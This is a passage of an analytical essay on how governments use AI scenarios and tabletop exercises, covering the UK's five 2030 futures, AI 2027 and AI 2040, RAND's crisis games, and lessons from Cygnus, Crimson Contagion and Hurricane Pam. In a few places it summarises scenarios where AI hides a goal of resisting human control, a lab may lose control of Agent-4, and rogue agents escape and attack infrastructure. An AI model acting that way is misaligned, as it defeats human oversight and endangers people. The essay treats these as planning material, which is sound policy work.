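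A sceptic can take this too far. The 20% is the chance of that particular story, and claims could double in other ways. If one of the steps fails, a different company might build the model, or small employers might adopt it first. Suppose that when the story fails, claims still double 40% of the time. The overall chance that they double is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52,

or 52%, more than twice the chance of the story itself. Someone who rejects the ten-step scenario as far-fetched hasn't yet said anything about the outcome the ministry should worry about.

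Before using a detailed scenario, the official should work out which of its details matter to the decision. Emergency payment rules would be useful if claims doubled for any reason, so it doesn't matter which company built the model. The usefulness of software that detects AI-written applications depends on a more specific development. If the software would be useful whenever the first two steps of the story happened, the chance of needing it would be 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The rest of the story may help the official imagine working in that office, but it shouldn't affect the budget.

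### What a good trial would measure

The best-established finding is that working through a scenario can change people's judgement of particular options, usually in the direction the scenario suggests. The evidence comes from experienced professionals assessing investments for public agencies, though without a control group. The evidence that scenarios improve decisions is weaker, because it comes mostly from students, games and recommendations that nobody had to carry out. The evidence that scenarios leave an organisation better prepared is the weakest. Rohrbeck and Kum's measure of "future preparedness" covered a company's planning habits, and they didn't test how well any company coped with a shock.

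A trial could measure all three outcomes in the same organisations. Researchers would first have to choose what to randomise, part of the question of the right unit of analysis that *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) discusses. Individual officials would be a poor choice, because they talk to one another and make plans together. A labour ministry with many local benefits offices could assign whole offices at random to three groups:

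- Offices in the first group would plan as usual.
- Offices in the second would spend a day on a briefing with a single forecast of how AI will affect claims.
- Offices in the third would spend a day working through three scenarios based on the same facts.

Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of scenarios from the effect of spending a day thinking about AI. All the offices would estimate the probability of AGI at the start and end, so the researchers could also see whether the scenarios had inflated those estimates.

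Over the next year, the researchers would record what each office spent and changed. People who didn't know which group an office belonged to would judge whether each change would help in several futures. The researchers would publish these criteria in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best.

After a year, the researchers would test preparedness with a surprise drill that simulated twice the normal number of claims at each office. The cause would be something none of the scenarios had mentioned, such as the failure of a large bank. If the scenario offices processed more claims correctly than the other offices, they would have learned something more general than how to respond to one scenario. The researchers would also report what the preparations had cost, since an office can do well in a drill by hiring far too many people.

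The trial would need to be larger than most of the studies so far. Suppose 30% of offices would pass the drill after ordinary planning and 60% would pass after using scenarios. The researchers would need about 42 offices in each of the three groups, or 126 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller improvement would take many more offices. Local offices can't rewrite benefits law, so the trial wouldn't show how a minister would respond to the same scenarios. But it would help the ministry decide whether to keep the exercise before every office takes part in another one.

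## How current AI scenarios are built

A labour ministry that wanted to run such an exercise in its offices wouldn't have to write the scenarios from scratch, because researchers inside and outside government have published several since 2025. Some follow Shell and describe a set of contrasting futures, while others tell one long story with dates.

### The British government's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030 for civil servants to test their plans against. Its writers chose six critical uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the most extreme outcomes they consider plausible by 2030:

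| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Access is high when many companies and countries compete to build the best models and anyone can afford to use them. Security is high when AI does what its operators intend and criminals gain little from it. (The scores are rough. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in one part of the document and a 2 in another.)

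The capability scores stand for three trajectories. At 1, progress has slowed, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3, current trends have continued, and it matches most people at most of them. At 5, progress has accelerated, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The other uncertainties separate scenarios that share a trajectory:

- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028. Firms use AI widely but don't trust it with much, growth hardly rises, and the people who lose work are mostly junior staff in a few industries.
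- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows here too, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best commercial ones. Many firms benefit, and so do hackers, whose attacks generally outpace defences.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks. The economy booms and unemployment stays stable.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI has the same abilities from 2029, but firms use it to replace staff. Unemployment reaches the level of a recession, only half of those replaced find new work, and much of the profit goes abroad.
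- **Take-Off:** From 2029 the United States and China race to deploy AI that outperforms experts. The leading system controls critical infrastructure and hides its goal of resisting human control.

The set includes futures that ministers would rather not discuss, such as Transformation Economy, in which tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises. The civil service could publish this partly because it said the document was not a statement of policy. The scenarios also leave out any response by the British government, so that departments can test any policy they like. Officials should remember this when they read the grimmer scenarios, since a real government would probably act before unemployment got that high.

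Wack wanted every set of scenarios to include one that matched what managers already expected. This set has no such scenario for an official who thinks AI is about to stall. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and is substantially more capable than it was in 2026.

A more serious gap is that no scenario combines human-level AI with slow adoption, the combination that Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view would predict. In the table, every scenario with a capability of 3 or more has an adoption of at least 4. In Slow Burn, firms adopt AI about as slowly as they once adopted electricity, held back by unreliable AI, legal liability, public opposition and their own difficulty in adapting, but the scenario also assumes that AI progress has slowed. The writers concede that adoption of human-level AI could be slow if laws, culture or firms' working practices got in the way.

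### What changed since the earlier set

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The 2026 team kept most of that framework but rewrote the stories. It made job displacement a separate uncertainty because people had been confusing how widely firms use AI with how many workers they replace. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The team raised adoption in "Transformation Economy" from 3 to 5 because mass job losses would require most firms to use AI. It also merged two scenarios about dangerous AI into "Take-Off", which made room for a more optimistic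 scenario, "Augmented Growth".

These corrections are sensible, but the first set of scenarios didn't appear until April 2025. A department that based a ten-year plan on it would have had to check the plan against new scenarios 14 months later.

### What departments do with the scenarios

The Government Office for Science warns readers that they will need to suspend some disbelief, and suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. In stress-testing, they run a policy through all five scenarios to see where it fails. In the third, they introduce a shock, such as the discovery that a safety check everyone relied on doesn't work. The Office also says officials should ask, among other questions, what they would have to measure to know which future was coming.

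The only detailed example of the scenarios being used comes from the health department. Its staff decided to take the existence of advanced AI for granted and focus on how to deploy it in health care. They kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropped the two slower scenarios, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each remaining scenario would mean for patients and staff.

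That is a reasonable way to look for what might break, because more capable AI will put more strain on the system. But it can't show which investments would be wasted if progress slowed. The health department wouldn't consider a future without very capable AI, which resembles the labour ministry official's mistake of refusing to consider one with AGI. An action is robust only if it also performs acceptably in Slow Burn.

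The case study describes how the health department adapted the scenarios but doesn't mention any decision that changed. The Government Office for Science says departments have used its scenarios widely to stress-test policies, but doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the recommended steps but includes no results from a department. In July 2026 the new scenarios had been out for only three weeks, so it was early to expect results from them, but the first set had been out for over a year.

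Thirteen government bodies contributed to the workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, isn't listed. For a benefits office, the most important number in the document is the share of displaced workers who find new jobs, which is only half. The document doesn't show how this number was derived, so an official can't tell whether it is an assumption or follows from the other assumptions.

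### A European set, and Shell's own

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, begins each scenario in *The future of AI* with a list of its assumptions. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, a few dominant companies sell capable agents and consolidate their power. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development. In Arms Race, state-backed American and Chinese projects compete. In Take-off, AI speeds up its own development until it is superintelligent. Each scenario has two endings, so readers can see how the same situation might turn out differently.

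CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team ruled out combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with about 20 outside experts. It also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its stated reason was that misuse matters more to policymakers, not that such futures are unlikely. This omission skews the scenarios towards bad outcomes.

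Neither organisation gives probabilities. CFG considered including them but decided that readers should concentrate on each future on its own. Leaving them out keeps a meeting from turning into an argument about percentages, and a ministry that needs probabilities to set a budget can get them from forecasters. But CFG also calls AI futures without disruption "unlikely", which is a probability too vague to use in a calculation.

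Shell's 2025 Energy Security Scenarios, which also cover AI, still use a recognisable version of the older method. CFG studied them as a model and reports that Shell's planners start by cataloguing the underlying drivers, then combine stories with numerical models of the energy system. Wack's team did much the same in working out who would need oil and who would want to sell it. The team changed managers' minds by asking them what miracles their own forecast required, which is hard to do through published scenarios without the manager in the room.

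CFG's lists of assumptions are a start, though. In the Plateau scenario, AI levels off only if good training data runs out, agents keep failing at long tasks, firms integrate AI slowly, and investors lose interest. An official who expects a plateau could say how likely each of these is, and whether AI could stall without it.

### One story with dates in it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027* as a single narrative. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research until a system called Agent-4 makes that research 50 times faster. OpenBrain isn't sure Agent-4 is aligned with its goals. It must choose between continuing, which may mean losing control of the system, and stopping, which would give up its lead to a Chinese competitor two months behind. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025)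 sums up the scenario's possible outcomes by 2030 as either utopia, at least from the American point of view, or total annihilation.

The AI 2027 team knows that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thinks specific hypotheses are worth having even when a particular one is improbable.

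*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, published in July 2026, describes what governments should do. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI companies make all their research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and each country can destroy the other's computing centres if the other cheats. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group says it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted.

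*AI 2040* recommends an agreement, Plan A. The authors don't expect it to happen, but they predict what would follow if it did, which makes *AI 2040* a fully conditional scenario. Readers who think Washington and Beijing will never sign such a deal can still check whether it would work. *AI 2027* was a forecast, which gave readers more reason to argue about the date.

### Whether a policy survives being written into a story

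The group's argument for writing stories at all is that they expose bad policies. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test: try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The authors think many proposals for dealing with AGI would fail. They give these examples, among others:

- **Nobody knows what the proposal means.** People call for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI, but some of them couldn't describe a single meeting of the body that would run it.
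- **It relies on a bad analogy.** Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation. If AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for, the story gets stuck.
- **It stops too early.** A country that wins the race to AGI might have a year before its rival catches up. Someone has to say what it does with the year.
- **It assumes that people will ignore their own interests.** Countries that sign a treaty may look for ways to break it.

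The test also revealed a mistake in the authors' own plan. They had the United States and China pausing development together, then realised that neither country could check on the other because much of the technology needed to do so didn't exist. They added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story.

Scenario scrutiny tests a policy much as Wack's three miracles tested a forecast, and it would be useful to the labour ministry. Suppose the official writes a story in which the emergency payment rules work. Claims double in January 2030, caseworkers skip most of the checks, and people get their money within a week. Then criminals notice the missing checks and use AI to submit thousands of false claims. The official now has a reason to add a simple identity check, which a discussion of "resilience" might never have produced.

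A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The authors compare the test to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should insist on seeing one, but shouldn't hire every builder who has one. Failing is also weaker evidence against a policy than it seems, because the result depends on which story someone chooses. For example, the authors argue that making AI companies liable for harm would do nothing about OpenBrain's dilemma, since no court would act in time, but they admit that liability could look much better to someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI. One reader commented that national leaders often act on pride or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be unrealistic.

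The group mentions other drawbacks. A reader can't tell which details matter or how confident the writer is in each, because nobody can write "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" into a story. Writing a scenario can also make its writers overconfident, an effect psychologists found in people who imagine election results. The group therefore recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds and plans to write more scenarios, which in practice brings it closer to the British approach. The ministry could combine the two approaches by writing a one-page story about its payment rules for each of the five British futures.

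### How the forecasts have moved

Critics can check the dates in a scenario. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles contained substantial errors. Part of the problem was that 2027 had been roughly the most likely year for AGI, whereas the newer figures were medians. If 2027 is the most likely year but AGI could also take decades, the median will be later than 2027 even if nobody has changed their mind. AI Futures Project admitted in the same post that it hadn't displayed the comparable figures very prominently.

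The forecasts have moved in both directions. In a model published in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By April 2026 the median was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

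The group has also graded its own scenario's predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the figure at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects by then, which apparently hasn't happened. Their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

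Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts again on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI would entirely replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect this to happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress.

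This rests on one company, and the margin is wide, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors also grade their own work and choose which measures to count. But they could grade it only because the story gave dates and numbers, whereas the British writers deliberately described outcomes in 2030 so that their scenarios wouldn't go out of date. For a ministry, the changes in the group's median are a reason not to tie a purchase to the latest one. A new benefits system takes three years to buy, and the median for an automated coder moved by more than a year in about three months.

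### What critics say about the single story

The AI policy specialist Séb Krier objected that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for the uncomfortable trial and error that real life requires. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the exact opposite is true, and that Krier mischaracterised the proposal and mostly asserted things without arguing for them. Krier's worry still applies to how people might use the document. An official who plans for a treaty in 2029 has no instructions for what to do if the talks fail, though the authors compare Plan A with four other plans.

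Some critics accept the story's premise and argue that the plan would fail anyway. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong post, considers both whether the plan would fail and whether it would destroy things the post's author values. One argument in the discussion around the post is that nuclear deterrence works because each side has radar and knows the other has it. With AI, a government might have to wait for notoriously divided experts to agree that the other side had cheated. Someone could make this argument whether or not they expected a treaty, and the plan could be changed in response.

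Another complaint in the discussion is that it isn't clear which parts of *AI 2040* are predictions and which are hopes. *AI 2040* explains this at the start. If an interested reader can still lose track, a minister who sees only an extract almost certainly will, so anyone quoting the scenario should label each part as a prediction or a hope.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the objection that the story contains unlikely events by arguing that a scenario without any would be even less likely. That is true of the future as a whole, but it doesn't help an official decide which unlikely event to prepare for. A set of scenarios would at least give the official several to consider.

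It is also uncertain who the story is for. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040: Plan A thread*, a reader doubts that something so strange will persuade politicians. The writers have talked to policymakers, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that *AI 2027* brought the group worldwide fame. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*.) However, there doesn't seem to be a published case of a legislature or ministry changing a decision because of either story. No one outside Washington and Beijing has the power to carry out most of Plan A, so it gives a labour ministry almost nothing to do.

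### What 2026 has done to the slower scenarios

CFG's Plateau, finished in April 2025, included dates and has aged badly. In the scenario, software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, which was correct, but progress flattens by late 2026 as data and investment run short. METR instead found progress speeding up at a leading company. Forecasters who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions for the whole year, and by early March its prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative.

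Slow Burn is harder to test, because its slowdown comes after 2028. In it, AI beats experts at software, cybersecurity and optimisation, but struggles to produce new insights in 2030. The list of fields where AI far outperforms experts doesn't include mathematics until the middle trajectory. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had already proved the Navier–Stokes result. One proof, or even dozens, doesn't show that AI outperforms mathematicians in general. But Slow Burn will be wrong before its slowdown begins if AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect.

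The assumption of slow adoption has held up much better than the assumption of slow progress. The Government Office for Science reports that only about a quarter of British firms use AI, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. So the evidence from 2026 points towards the combination that the Office's scenarios leave out, in which AI is very capable but most employers haven't reorganised around it.

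The office encourages departments to write their own versions. In an afternoon, the labour ministry's official could write a scenario with capability at 3 and adoption at 2. Few employers lay people off, so the number of claimants rises slowly. But claimants don't need an employer's permission to use AI, and they start sending in more applications and appeals than caseworkers can read. The ministry then needs software that can handle far more paperwork per claimant, and it might never use the capacity for twice as many claimants.

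## What happens when officials play through an AI scenario

In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles, such as minister or company executive, and make decisions together as a scenario unfolds. Other people decide how their own characters behave, whereas an official writing a scenario alone has to decide this for everyone in it. Emergency planners and armed forces have long rehearsed this way, and officials in several countries have recently begun doing it for AI.

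RAND runs one of the best-documented series of these games, on a platform called Infinite Potential. RAND researcher Rich Girven counted 52 games in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

### How a "day after" game runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game format that takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually discuss a single crisis. In the Robot Insurgency games, they acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. Each player represented the interests of a post but did not have to imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator chaired the meeting as national security adviser.

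1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers their questions. It takes place 12 to 18 months from now, in a world that is otherwise like today's.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means, compare courses of action and recommend one to the president.
3. The crisis develops, usually for the worse. An expert briefs the players again, and they make a second recommendation.
4. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some games they also work backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis.

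A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare several games of the same scenario, looking for the judgements players struggled to make and the capabilities and plans they wished they had.

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide, and have started taking over factories.

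### Why players argue less about the premise

A sceptic can answer "no" when asked whether AI agents could escape human control by next year, but not when told that 26 people are dead and asked what the president should do. De Geus similarly told Shell's managers to imagine that oil had already fallen to $16. A game adds some social pressure, because the other players are waiting for a recommendation and the sceptic's role is to give one.

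The order of events in Robot Insurgency probably helps too. The first turn is about a cyberattack, which most security officials would find believable. By the time anyone mentions rogue AI, the players have already recommended a response and have a reason to ask whether it will still work.

Players can still disagree about what is happening in a scenario. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on "day after" exercises they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

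That debate was partly reasonable, since a government shouldn't use emergency powers against an ordinary crime wave. But an official who would have said "AGI won't arrive" can also avoid a decision by saying "This isn't a crisis yet." A facilitator could ask that official what would make it a crisis.

Disputing a claim is sometimes the right response within a game. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on games in which players face an acute crisis that also signals where AI is heading. China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for immediate support. According to Girven, the need for credible technical verification was a recurring theme over six games. A player who doubted the company's claim could therefore usefully ask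 who in government would be able to test it.

A game that starts on the day after the event starts too late for players to prevent it. RAND's researchers think the American government is more likely to react to particular AGI crises than to rely mainly on policies made in advance. If so, rehearsing crises makes sense. But players who only do that may come away wanting better emergency plans when a cheaper step two years earlier would have helped more. Working backwards is meant to correct this, so it seems a mistake to leave it out of any game.

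The near date lets players rely on what they know about present staff and systems, but it also limits what they can study. For example, a labour ministry couldn't use an 18-month scenario to study a benefits software purchase that takes three years.

### What RAND's players concluded

In the Robot Insurgency games, the players' response depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could hardly do both, so players in every game wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks.

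They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. When they discussed which infrastructure to unplug first, they realised they didn't know what was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

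The games closest to the labour ministry's problem are about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. One scenario was an economic crisis, and the other concerned businesses and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might not cope. The overall conclusion was that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond."

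The scenarios already assumed that AI was causing profound economic disruption, so the agreement among 26 groups isn't evidence that AI will displace workers quickly. The players' doubts about the government's tools are more informative, because some players had worked with those tools.

"Every tool" may be too strong. In 2020 the United States added $600 a week to unemployment benefits soon after the first lockdowns. Outdated state computer systems delayed many payments and criminals stole a lot of money, but most of the help arrived. A ministry could test the players' judgement of its own tools by measuring how many claims its software and staff can process in a week.

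Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency games, and 11 of those were in one game. In another, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a wide range of experience, which is sensible when nobody is an expert on AGI. But junior analysts who learn from a game that the government has no plan don't have the authority to order one.

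### Letting the players create the future

Players of Intelligence Rising, a board game about competition to build advanced AI, develop the scenario as they play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game as lasting four to five hours, with four teams playing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The game's designers have tried to shorten it, but one of them, Ross Gruetzemacher, said that "it just doesn't work".

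Sceptics who play through a scenario don't have to accept as a premise that powerful AI exists, because they watch their own team and its rivals decide to build it. A player who starts out thinking no government would take such a risk may take it after a few rounds, for fear that another team will.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played over four years. They report that races between teams were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments'. They also think the game helped participants appreciate how complex and uncertain AI governance is.

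The lessons about races are plausible but partly reflect the game's rules. The designers had to decide how quickly research leads to dangerous AI and what a team gains by developing it first, and smaller rewards for winning might have produced more cooperation. The evidence also comes from what the facilitators remember. Most players weren't officials, and the designers hadn't yet published their separate evaluation of what participants learned.

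### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a scenario workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a full-day event with about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants received a background paper beforehand and discussed the scenarios in smaller groups, under a rule against revealing who had said what.

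The five scenarios describe AI in 2030. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI is advanced but falls short of AGI, and society becomes dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence. Two or more competing actors control it in one scenario, a single actor controls it in another, and nobody controls it in the remaining one.

The organisers asked participants to set aside which scenarios were most likely and consider "What if they occurred?" They included a scenario in which AI progress stalls, even though they thought it unlikely. This gave sceptics one future they could believe in and a reason to work through the others in return.

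The main recommendation was that governments start preparing for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Others were to strengthen cyber defences, to identify areas where AI adoption may need limits, and to prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. Canada could begin the work on cyber defences and adoption limits by itself, but preventing AGI development would need the agreement of the United States and China. The organisers published these recommendations as a summary of the discussion, so not every participant or department necessarily supports them.

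People can sometimes agree that AI is important without scenarios or games. In January 2026, US Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts from RAND and other institutions. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks, even though its timeline is uncertain and the idea of AGI is disputed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). An exercise should therefore reveal something more specific, such as that nobody knows which systems to unplug.

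### Saying, deciding and doing

A player may say that the government needs an emergency plan, recommend one during the game and then return to an office where nobody writes it. Good evidence that players say a plan is needed, or recommend one, is therefore only weak evidence that anyone will write it.

| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 4 games (Smith and colleagues) | 50 players, about a third of them current or former officials | What players said, and the responses they favoured |
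| Economic and civil-society games, 26 (Shenk, Girven and colleagues) | People from government, business and civil society | What players warned of and recommended |
| European exercises, 3 (Shamir and colleagues) | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | What players debated and wanted to have ready |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Mostly people outside government | How teams played, as facilitators remember it |
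| Ottawa workshop (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | What participants discussed and recommended |

None of these results covers what the participants' institutions did afterwards. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't either. It describes ten games about an accidentally released, AI-generated virus, in which 119 participants proposed capabilities and plans that nobody has yet had to use.

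Even the first two results are less separate than they look in the table. RAND's notetakers record both what players ask for and what their discussion implies they need, so some of the "needs" are the analysts' interpretation. Players can also ask for anything without having to fund it, whereas in a real ministry a secure backup system competes for money with hospitals and pensions.

To find out whether exercises lead to preparation, it helps to look at older ones that a real disaster followed.

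### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The exercise began in the seventh week of the outbreak. A vaccine was on order but hadn't arrived, and planners expected several hundred thousand deaths.

The official report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons. For example, local plans didn't fit together, and nobody had worked out how social care would cope if hospitals discharged large numbers of patients.

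The government acted on some of this. It set up a board to improve readiness, and officials drafted emergency legislation that they later adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose first report appeared in July 2024, heard that officials had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons when the pandemic struck. The unfinished work included plans for social care.

One reason was that the government moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2021 that 56 of the 94 full-time posts in the central emergency planning unit had gone to that work. The decision was defensible, because a no-deal exit was a serious possibility with a set date, while nobody knew when a pandemic would come. A recession or an election could draw staff away from the labour ministry's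 AGI plans in the same way.

Acting on all 22 lessons still wouldn't have been enough. The inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning focused on influenza and on coping with widespread infection rather than preventing it. The exercise started in week seven of the outbreak, too late for officials to practise stopping it early. Alice, a smaller exercise held earlier in 2016, used a coronavirus, MERS, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but little came of those either.

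Players in an exercise may accept the scenario but refuse to make a decision it requires. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that during Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic flu simulation, he was asked to approve emptying intensive care beds to free resources for patients with a better chance of survival, and that he refused. His refusal was useful because it showed that a plan relying on a minister to give such an order might fail.

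### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

The health department's after-action report found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, that the department lacked clear authority and enough money to lead the response, and that states didn't know how to request supplies. American manufacturers also couldn't make enough protective equipment or ventilators.

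Officials had almost no time to fix these problems, because the department finished its report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. The White House later cited a September 2019 order on better influenza vaccines as its response to the exercise, but that order couldn't supply masks or settle who was in charge. In March 2020 the government put FEMA, its disaster agency, in charge of coordinating the response, which the health department had been leading.

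Bad timing is only a partial excuse, because officials had seen some of these problems before. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes. It cited weaknesses that had persisted for more than a decade, including unclear roles. Crimson Contagion's organisers had diagnosed the problems accurately, but the department didn't need another diagnosis.

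### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for Pam, an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. FEMA paid for the exercise after years of requests. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

Two congressional inquiries, the House's *A Failure of Initiative* and the Senate's *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, examined what happened between the Pam exercise and Katrina. Some of the planning helped. Much as the Pam planners had proposed, rescuers took people from the floodwater to temporary collection points, and medical staff set up a large treatment centre at Louisiana State University. Katrina killed far fewer people than the Pam scenario had projected, probably well under 2,000, mostly because many more residents left beforehand than the scenario had assumed.

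Other work was incomplete. FEMA postponed follow-up sessions, partly for lack of travel money, and some didn't take place until the summer of 2005. Pam's planners had also concentrated on what to do after the storm hit, which left a gap in the plans for evacuating people without cars. Louisiana's transport department accepted responsibility for those evacuations in April 2005, but Senate investigators found that it had done nothing to prepare for them when Katrina arrived four months later.

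Pam did more than either pandemic exercise to prepare people for the disaster that came. Its participants wrote parts of an operational plan together during the exercise, instead of listing lessons for someone else to act on. But as with the pandemic exercises, follow-up stalled where it depended on a later budget or an uninterested department.

These three exercises are famous because disasters followed and exposed what remained undone. If an exercise led a city to repair a levee in time, no one would hold an inquiry, so official reports probably make exercises look less useful than they are. Still, these three show that experienced officials can take part in an exercise, agree on what is wrong and fail to fix much of it.

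### The case against rehearsing catastrophe

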